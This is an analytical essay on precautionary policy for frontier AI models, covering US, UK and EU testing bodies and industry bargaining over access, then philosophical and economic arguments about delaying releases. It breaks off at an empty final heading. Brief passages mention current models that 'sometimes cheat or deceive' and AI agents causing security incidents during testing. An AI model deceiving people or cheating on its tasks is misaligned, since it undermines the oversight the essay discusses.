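# Precaution in frontier AI policy, and how industry lobbying and staff movement affect it

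## The parties, their powers and the basic terms

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Several governments want these companies to take precautions with a new model before anyone has proved it dangerous, for instance by letting officials test it first or by holding back its release. Governments can seldom order these precautions. They mostly have to ask for them, and they rely on a small number of officials who know the technology well enough to argue about it. Developers want to hire the same kind of people. How does it affect a government's ability to insist on caution when the officials who negotiated for it go to work for the developers?

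Lobbying is communication intended to change what legislators or officials decide. Industry does not always lobby for less oversight. OpenAI has asked US policymakers to increase funding for the government's testing centre, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The British trade body techUK, in its *Budget Bytes*, counted extra funding for the UK's testing institute among the requests it had won. Staff movement, commonly called the revolving door, is people moving in either direction between government and the companies it oversees. A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models.

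How much a safety institute can find out depends on its access to models. Access is voluntary when a developer can legally refuse it, and compulsory when refusal can lead to a fine or a ban. The United States and the United Kingdom test models by agreement with developers, while the European Union has had compulsory powers since August 2026. The difference is smaller in practice, because a government may wait months to use compulsory powers, or may have other ways to pressure a company without them.

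### The US centre, CAISSI

The American body has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows a September 2026 order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as described in ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

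The centre's work has changed less than its name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These cover testing before and after a model's release. At the same time, NIST announced that it had renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so the terms of a signed agreement last only as long as both sides still want them.

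CAISI has very little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and he proposed an amendment for that sum but then withdrew it.

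Its leadership is unsettled too. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had no permanent head. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, a Reuters story carried by CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others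 expect the closer tie to bring it more attention and perhaps more funding. Both accounts of the new arrangement rest on unnamed sources, and there is no public example yet of an altered finding.

The public now sees less of the centre's work. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, Transformer reported, and by August members of Congress were asking why. On 24 November the centre did ask for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about how to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. The draft is a guide to method and does not assess a named company's product.

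CAISSI has no legal power over developers. NIST states that the leading companies work with it "on a voluntary basis", and nobody at those companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to act on its results. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, kept government access to models voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and works with officials to pick those partners. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorise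 a compulsory licence or permit.

The order does not mention CAISI, though it lists the director of NIST among the officials to consult. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so as worded it would exclude a model that was dangerous only in biology. The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check what participating companies had agreed to.

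The US government can compel a developer, but its powers to do so lie outside the safety institute. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, with little effect on what followed. Separately, the Defense Department has labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic has sued. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports a warning, made amid that dispute, from a policy analyst at the Cato Institute that officials could use their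 say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. A developer may therefore have reason to worry about declining to take part in the testing framework, even though it is legally free to decline.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no regulatory powers either, but it has far more money. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, and says the British government granted it £240 million in 2025 and that it spends about £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

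The Associated Press puts the budget of the American centre, CAISI, at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are probably compatible, because Transformer counts the loan as part of CAISI's funding and the Associated Press does not.

AISI tests the most powerful models before release, by agreement with their developers. Its influence comes from the quality of its work and its place in government. It gives its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. One sign of the quality of its work is in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found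 and none from CAISI. This is suggestive, but developers decide what the cards include, and CAISI could not publish its own account.

The British government also depends on the developers for resources. Its new biosecurity programme, which is separate from AISI, will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK. The government is putting £165 million of its own money into the programme.

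### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office regulates AI models as well as testing them. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and draws on the Commission's budget. It enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

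Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the procedure, which runs in stages. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning of possible fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can move to Article 92 and evaluate the model itself.

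The office used the first of these powers within a month. It sent questions about safety, security and outside evaluation to developers of some of the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. The legal force of these letters is less certain. The lawyer Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information". In a neighbouring part of the Act, which covers AI systems, recipients of a simple request need not reply, but they can be fined for a misleading reply.

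The office's obvious weakness is its small staff. It employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The unit that evaluates models had 36 when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers this nowhere near enough.

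Lawmakers and the Commission also disagree about what the law covers. Benifei and three other lawmakers argue that the rules do not cover research, testing and development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onward if a provider's loss of control over a model affects the EU's internal market. This matters because OpenAI's agents caused their recent security incidents during testing, before any sale. Even a legal right to a model does not guarantee access to it. According to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, the EU waited months to test Mythos after the American export controls, and an unnamed EU official conceded that this could happen again. Fining Anthropic could not have removed the obstacle, because it came from another government.

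### Why governments have to negotiate

Outsiders can test a car on sale more freely than an unreleased AI model. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the measurements and uses them to set national standards. It can test any car on sale without the manufacturer's consent. An unreleased AI model is stored on computers that the developer controls. Unless the law requires otherwise, an outside tester sees only the version that the developer provides, for as long as the developer provides it.

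The developer also holds most of the evidence about how a model behaves. An AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) can book the right flight and make a serious mistake on the way, so an evaluator has to see every step it took. When the agent runs inside the company, the company has those records. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how AI agents are tested, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for checking how safely they act in the real world. Without one, officials must also bargain over how much testing is enough. Independent evaluation firms depend on developers too, because developers invite them in and can limit their access or drop them.

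Compulsory powers reduce the bargaining but do not end it. The AI Office holds informal compliance talks with providers, and it sent its training-data requests to companies that had not joined those talks. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has proposed talks with the main developers about pacing the technology, which would require their cooperation and probably Washington's.

The terms of a voluntary scheme are open to bargaining from the start. An early, unsigned draft of the American order would have made the government's review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, and the signed order has 30. This sequence alone cannot show how much of the change the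 companies caused, but it does show that officials and developers negotiate terms such as the number of days, which models count, and whether a company may refuse.

A government that wants to question a developer's safety claims needs staff who could have run the developer's tests themselves, but such people can earn much more in industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July that this makes experts in testing and evaluation especially hard to recruit. His answer, FedScoop reported, was an organisation that talented people would join for "tours of duty". These tours end after a few years, and the companies that most need the departing staff's experience are the ones whose models they have been testing.

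## What a precautionary approach means

A precautionary approach means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. The idea developed in environmental and health regulation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators in these fields had often waited for proof that a product caused harm, and by then many people were already ill, as with asbestos and lung disease. Lawyers and philosophers have since written many versions of a "precautionary principle", and these would have governments do quite different things.

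To illustrate the differences, suppose a developer plans to release a new model in four weeks. Its testers want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so they give harmless laboratory tasks to volunteers with no training in biology. Volunteers who use the model do somewhat better than those who use only a search engine. But the groups are small, the difference could be due to chance, and outside experts disagree about the results. A larger trial would take three months.

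### Three official texts

The best-known version of the precautionary approach is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

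In the invented case, this means the government could not refuse to act merely because the trial was inconclusive. It could still refuse for another reason, such as cost, and the developer would have no new duty until the government acted. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions complies with this wording, so long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. Principle 15 also leaves open who has the burden of proof, meaning whether those who want to release a model must show that it is safe or those who want to restrict it must show that it is dangerous.

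The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* is stronger. It came out of a 1998 conference held by the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), with about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. Under the statement, any threat of harm to human health or the environment calls for precautions, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". The proponent of the activity, not the public, has the burden of proof. In the invented case, the developer would have to show that the model was safe. The small trial does not show this, so the developer would have to wait for the larger one or find other evidence. The government would have to run an open process that included people whom the release might affect, and consider alternatives such as no release.

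The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the company has to reach some threshold of proof, and that the dispute is over where the threshold lies. Critics sometimes assume that the company must prove safety with absolute certainty, which the encyclopedia calls a misconception. It also describes a way to share the burden, in which officials first produce some evidence that serious harm is possible and the company then has to supply information about its product. The small trial would probably be enough evidence from the officials. Sharing the burden also gives the developer a reason to run good tests. If its model counted as safe until somebody proved otherwise, the developer might prefer not to look for dangers.

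The third text, the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), is more of a manual. It explains when the Commission would rely on the principle and what it would do next. Officials first identify a possible harmful effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as they can. If the data are too limited or inconclusive to determine the risk, officials may act without waiting for more. They should consider a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. Whether to act is a political decision about how much risk a society will accept, and officials may decide to fund research or to do nothing.

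If officials act, the measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen, treat comparable cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as the science develops. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so the company already has the burden of proof. For most other products, the consumer has to demonstrate the danger, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. The European Commission would shift that burden to the producer case by case, but not as a general rule.

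All three texts concern health and the environment, so the invented case goes slightly beyond their scope. Under the Commission's approach, the disputed trial could be a trigger, meaning a finding or level of evidence that prompts a precautionary measure. The government could order a three-month delay and make the developer responsible for the larger trial. It would have to treat a rival with similar results the same way, and reconsider when the new results arrived. It would struggle to defend a permanent ban if a less restrictive measure protected people equally well.

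### Harm, evidence and measure

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. Turner and Hartzell set them out as a damage condition (the harm feared), a knowledge condition (the evidence that suffices) and a remedy (the measure required). If an activity might cause the harm and the evidence is good enough, somebody should take the measure. A version becomes stronger when it covers lesser harms, accepts weaker evidence or requires a more drastic measure.

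The Wingspread Statement covers any harm to health, so it would apply to a model that gave bad advice about diet. The Rio Declaration covers "serious or irreversible damage", which would probably exclude that model but include one that helped with biological weapons. A version of the principle limited to mass deaths would not apply to most AI products.

The standard of evidence matters more in the invented case. If a bare possibility of harm is enough, every capable model meets the condition before anyone has tested it. Turner and Hartzell describe a stricter standard, which requires some preliminary evidence that the activity will have the effect and some reason to think the effect would be very harmful. The small trial arguably meets it. If the standard is a statistically reliable result, the trial falls short and the developer can release on schedule. But the principle would then no longer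 apply to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

Statistical convention can decide this question without anyone noticing. To avoid false alarms, scientists usually assume there is no effect until they have strong evidence of one. By that convention the trial found no significant effect, and the developer could truthfully say so. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that regulators should worry more about missing a real danger. On their view, officials should ask how large an effect the trial could have missed, since a trial with small groups can miss a large one.

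Measures vary just as widely. Turner and Hartzell distinguish between abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and repairing it afterwards. The developer could withhold the model or release it with filters that block dangerous questions about biology. It could also pay in advance for systems that detect an outbreak early or treat the victims. Somebody has to pay for each of these measures, and the Wingspread sentence about taking precautions does not specify who should.

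In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel describes how critics usually divide the principle into weak and strong versions. In a weak version, uncertainty does not justify inaction, but whoever wants a restriction normally still has to argue for it, though with less than full proof. A strong version requires precaution against any hazard that is scientifically plausible and serious. Strong versions often move the burden of proof to the developer, but they don't have to. The Wingspread conference had to add a separate sentence to move it, and a government could instead keep the burden on its own officials and let them act on slight evidence.

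Manson called one extreme version the "catastrophe principle", which applies whenever a catastrophic harm is merely possible. In the invented case, it would forbid the developer to release the model and require the government to stop any attempt. But the model might also have helped to end a pandemic, so the same rule forbids delaying its release. The objection that strong precaution is incoherent stems from this contradiction.

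### Gardiner's core and Steel's version

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher, proposed in 2006 to start from the cases where precaution is easiest to defend. His "core" principle uses a rule from decision theory called maximin: compare the worst outcome of each option, and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is too timid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that pays 7 or 6 and another that pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, and gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applies it only under four conditions:

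1. Nobody can estimate the odds of the outcomes, or the estimates are very unreliable.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

In the invented case, the first condition holds because the experts cannot agree on the odds. The third holds if the model might enable a mass-casualty attack, and the small trial gives some support for the fourth. Whether the second holds depends on the model. The public would lose little by waiting three months for a slightly better chatbot, but could lose a lot by waiting that long for a model that designs new antibiotics. If all four conditions are met, the developer should withhold the model and the government should make sure it does. The developer could object by producing reliable odds, or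 by showing that the delay would do real damage.

Steel summarises the conditions more strictly. On his account the precaution must be sure to prevent the catastrophe, and it must cost very little. The guarantee is hard to give when there are several developers. Suppose that a rival's model, already on sale, might provide the same help with weapons. Score an attack as −100 and the delay as −1:

| | Only this model would help an attacker | Neither model would help | Both models would help |
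|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Withhold | −1 | −1 | −101 |

Maximin now recommends release, since its worst outcome is −100 and the worst outcome of withholding is −101. Another rule, minimax regret, recommends withholding. Regret is the gap between what an option yields and the best that any option would have yielded in the same circumstances. Withholding the model can never cause a regret greater than 1, while release can cause a regret of 99. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same kind of conflict in Sven Ove Hansson's example of treating a dying lake with a chemical that might not work. The situation in the table does not meet Gardiner's conditions, because withholding one model no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum. A government could restore that guarantee if it could delay both models, but would need some other argument if it could delay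 only one.

Steel objects that the core covers only easy decisions, since nearly every rule recommends a cheap measure that is certain to avert a catastrophe. His version, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, begins with a rule about how to decide: uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. Officials then fill in the three parts (harm, evidence and measure), subject to proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle, applied with the same standards of harm and evidence, must not also recommend against the measure. Efficiency means choosing the least costly measure that passes this check.

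To apply a precautionary approach, officials choose a safety target and then look for the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent results. In the invented case, the target might be that no decision about the model should lead to mass deaths. A bare possibility is too low a standard, because a delay could also possibly lead to mass deaths. Officials could instead require some experimental evidence of the specific harm, even if it is weak. The small trial provides that evidence against release, and nobody has comparable evidence against a three-month wait, so the wait passes. But if filters would meet the target at a lower cost, the wait would be inefficient, and the developer should install them and release the model. The government's job is to set the target, decide who has to prove what, and check that the filters work.

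In the economist Alan Randall's framework, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a precautionary measure should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. The more evidence a measure is likely to produce, the less evidence officials need before they impose it. A three-month delay that includes a trial is therefore easier to justify than an indefinite delay with no plan to gather evidence.

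### How precaution differs from related ideas

Precaution differs from preventing a known risk. The European Environment Agency says that confusing definitions of prevention, risk, uncertainty and ignorance, among other concepts, hinder a common understanding of precaution. A filter would be ordinary prevention if the larger trial showed that the model made volunteers much more successful, but it is a precaution while the experts disagree about whether the effect exists. The developer does the same engineering in both cases, but the government has different grounds for requiring it.

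Cost-benefit analysis assigns each outcome a money value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results for each option. Suppose that the delay would cost $200 million and would remove all risk of an attack that would cost $1 trillion. The delay is worth it if the probability of the attack is above 1 in 5,000, because $200 million is one five-thousandth of $1 trillion. If one expert puts the probability at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in a million, the first would withhold the model and the second would release it, and the small trial cannot show which of them is right.

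A precautionary approach can still take cost into account. The European Commission includes an economic analysis where feasible, though it gives public health more weight than money. "Cost-effective" has a narrower meaning in the Rio Declaration, where it requires officials to find the cheapest way of reaching a given level of safety but not to judge whether that level is worth its price. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) insist on this distinction in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They note that even Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whose *Laws of Fear* is an influential criticism of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

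Permissionless innovation is the view that people should be free to build and sell new technology without asking first, and that governments should deal with harms as they appear. The burden of proof is on whoever wants a restriction. In the invented case, the developer would release the model in four weeks, and the government would step in only once it could show harm. In *The idea of precaution*, Randall relays a warning that if products are treated as safe until someone proves them harmful, both the harm and the cost of preventing it may be enormous by the time there is proof.

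Resilience means preparing to absorb harm. Vaccine stocks, spare hospital beds and laboratories that can quickly identify a new pathogen would help after an attack, whether or not the attacker used an AI model. A government can build them without settling the dispute over the trial, and it needs nothing from the developer. Resilience overlaps with precaution, because Turner and Hartzell count a repair system set up in advance as a precaution. It also affects the argument for delay, because a country that can contain an outbreak faces a less severe worst case, which makes Gardiner's third condition harder to satisfy there.

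### Legal scholars on AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The precautionary principle has spread from environmental law into treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and they conclude that it is now a general principle of international law. They think enough experts fear extinction for AI to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They also cite courts that have treated precaution as part of a state's duty to take reasonable care. In 2011, for instance, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea applied that duty where there were "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, they invoke the right to life, because human-rights courts already exist to hear such claims.

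The weakest step in Druzin and colleagues' argument is their claim about general international law. They themselves cite a 2006 World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, which found that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. They also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who limits the principle to the environment. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2024 that states must apply a precautionary approach, but its opinion was about greenhouse gases and the sea. Extending that approach to AI is an argument by analogy, and they cite no court that has accepted it.

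A more modest reading is that the principle permits a state to act but doesn't oblige it to. That would help a government that wanted to keep a foreign model off its market. In a 2001 case on asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a state may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. The experts who were worried by the small trial could provide such an opinion. But the asbestos case concerned trade in goods, so the ruling may not apply straightforwardly to an online AI service.

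Druzin and colleagues go further than the courts on the burden of proof. They would keep AI products off the market until the products' potential adverse effects are "fully understood", partly because the developer holds most of the information. They admit that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to interpret a river treaty as doing so. Taken literally, their standard would block the invented model even if the larger trial found that it didn't help with weapons, because its other effects would remain unknown.

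The duty falls on states. In the hypothetical case, the government would have to investigate the trial results, take reasonable measures and share what it learned with other governments. The developer would have only the duties that its own government imposed. The argument about extinction fits this case imperfectly, because a biological attack could kill a great many people without threatening the species. The right to life and the earlier health cases would better support action.

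The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote at length, draws the opposite conclusion about existential risk. He considers the benefits of AI certain and sees no consensus that the danger is real, so he would postpone regulation until officials know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin also warn that rules based on exaggerated fears slow the adoption of useful technology. Their point about lost benefits is compatible with Principle 15, which calls only for cost-effective measures. McGinnis's advice to wait is harder to reconcile with Principle 15, which forbids postponing such measures because of uncertainty.

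## Arguments for and against precaution in frontier AI

The case for holding back a frontier model before anyone has proved it dangerous rests on three premises:

1. Some of the possible harms are catastrophic, and nobody could undo them.
2. Proof of danger may come only after the harm has happened.
3. Waiting keeps choices open, because a developer can release a model later but cannot take back a disaster.

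If all three are true, a short delay can be justified even when the model is probably safe. Critics dispute each of them and also argue that a delay achieves nothing if a rival releases a similar model anyway.

### The value of waiting

The argument for keeping choices open comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could later restore. If people preserve the land this year, they can still build on it next year, when they know more about what it is worth. This gives preservation an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument doesn't assume a dislike of risk, so it applies even to a decision-maker who cares only about average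 results.

An invented example shows how this works for an AI model. A safe release is worth 100, and a disastrous one is worth −2,000. The developer can wait three months for a test, which subtracts 10. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If the model fails the test, the developer shelves it, which is worth 0.

The delay changes the outcome only if the model is dangerous and the test catches it. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, this happens with probability 0.8p and saves 2,000, an average saving of 1,600p. The delay is worthwhile if 1,600p is more than 10, which means p is above 0.625%, or 1 in 160.

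| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| 2% | 58 | 80 | 0 |
| 10% | −110 | 40 | 0 |
| 20% | −320 | −10 | 0 |

If the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.5%, the developer should release it at once. At 2% or 10%, the developer should wait for the test. At 20%, it should give up on the model, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous models and the remaining risk cancels out the whole gain from the safe ones.

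Now suppose that people could mostly undo the disaster, so that it cost only 100. The test would be worth 80p, and the delay would be worthwhile only if p, the chance of danger, were above 12.5%. The threshold is 20 times higher, although the test is just as good and the delay costs the same.

A model with a 2% chance of being dangerous is almost certainly safe, but delaying it is still clearly the better choice. A developer that waited for proof of danger would therefore make a serious mistake in this case. Experts don't need to agree on an exact probability, only on whether it is above or below 1 in 160.

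### How fast a whole economy should adopt AI

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

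Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but it seems less likely as time passes without one. Suppose people initially put the chance that a disaster is coming at 10%, and that if one is coming, it would arrive at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, their estimate falls to about 4%.

A planner who wants the best result for society should switch a sector to the new technology when

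$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha$ is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the current belief that a disaster is coming ($\mu$), the rate at which it would arrive ($\lambda$), the chance that the sector could not switch back ($\eta$), and what the sector would then lose. That loss is the old technology's future output plus the damage ($\delta$) that exceeds the new technology's benefits. The discount rate is $\rho$, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the growth rates of the two technologies.

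The economy should therefore adopt the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Adoption should usually be slow at first and speed up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

A more surprising result is that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. As the new technology's growth rate $g_N$ rises towards $\rho$, the formula's last term becomes very large, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. Faster progress can still justify more adoption in the short run, because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

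Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If the government cannot set such taxes, it can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a slow rollout better than it supports a pause in training, because it deals with how widely people use a technology. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it. They advise caution in interpreting their results, which depend on their assumptions.

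### Whether waiting produces evidence

One of those assumptions is that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. The wilderness case also depends on this assumption. Hanemann (1985) calls it "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*, because the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models AI adoption when people can learn about harms only by using AI. The model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes any harm more likely to show. For example, if using AI is worth 1 per period and there is a 30% chance that it does damage of 4 per period, full use in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it. If it isn't, they gain another 1 in the second period,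 which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The total expected value is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.43, so society should use AI straight away despite the expected loss in the first period.

The case for full early adoption depends on being able to stop later. When Gans assumes that adoption can't be reversed, there is again a reason to limit early use. With the same payoffs but a 20% chance of harm, the best level of use in the first period is 100% if people can stop later and about 69% if they can't. Some early use is worthwhile even then, because people would learn nothing without it.

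In the worked example, the test provides information about a model's dangers without requiring its release. If the test caught only 20% of dangerous models, the delay would be worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeded 2.5%, instead of 0.625%. If it caught 5%, the threshold would be 10%. A laboratory trial can probably show whether a model helps a beginner with a biological procedure, but it is much less likely to show how the model will affect elections or jobs. Precaution before release therefore makes most sense for dangers that testers can look for in advance, which include some of the most catastrophic ones.

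Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses the same reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to explain why he has changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks it made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act on their own and sometimes cheat or deceive, so he now expects researchers to learn a lot from extra time with them.

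Waiting for evidence also carries a political risk. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, agrees that most learning comes from use, but points out that the industry gains political power as it grows. By the time officials know which rule is best, they may no longer be able to pass it or reverse an earlier decision. Callander would give a suitable agency authority over AI before the industry is strong enough to prevent it, and would try to keep market power from turning into political power. He does not conclude that the government should hold the industry back.

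The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this problem as an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but governments that wait for strong evidence may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend a particular policy. In the worked example, though, the two mistakes are far from equal, since an unnecessary delay costs 10 and an unprevented disaster costs 2,000.

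### Paralysis and incoherence

Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction, just as Manson's catastrophe principle forbids both releasing a model and delaying it. He thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks.

Steel's consistency requirement is one way to avoid this. The option-value argument avoids it by comparing the average result of every option. In the worked example, there is a single best choice at every chance of danger except a few exact thresholds, where two options tie. But this method requires someone to estimate the chance of danger, at least roughly, and many supporters of precaution turned to the principle because they thought nobody could.

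The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved that always preferring the option less likely to end in a fatal outcome conflicts with a few modest requirements of rational choice. One of these is, roughly, that people would at some rate trade a higher risk of the fatal outcome for a better chance of something good. Otherwise, society would have to give up a cure for malaria to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999%.

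Peterson's proof is a serious problem for anyone who gives preventing human extinction absolute priority over every other goal. It does not affect the worked example, because that example sets an exchange rate in which one disaster is as bad as 20 safe releases are good. It also does not rule out Gardiner's core principle in the cases he meant it for, where the gains from taking the risk matter little.

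Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks. This criticism is fair when officials fear only that a powerful model might do something terrible, but less so when they can name the harm and a test for it, as they can with a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

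### The benefits lost by waiting

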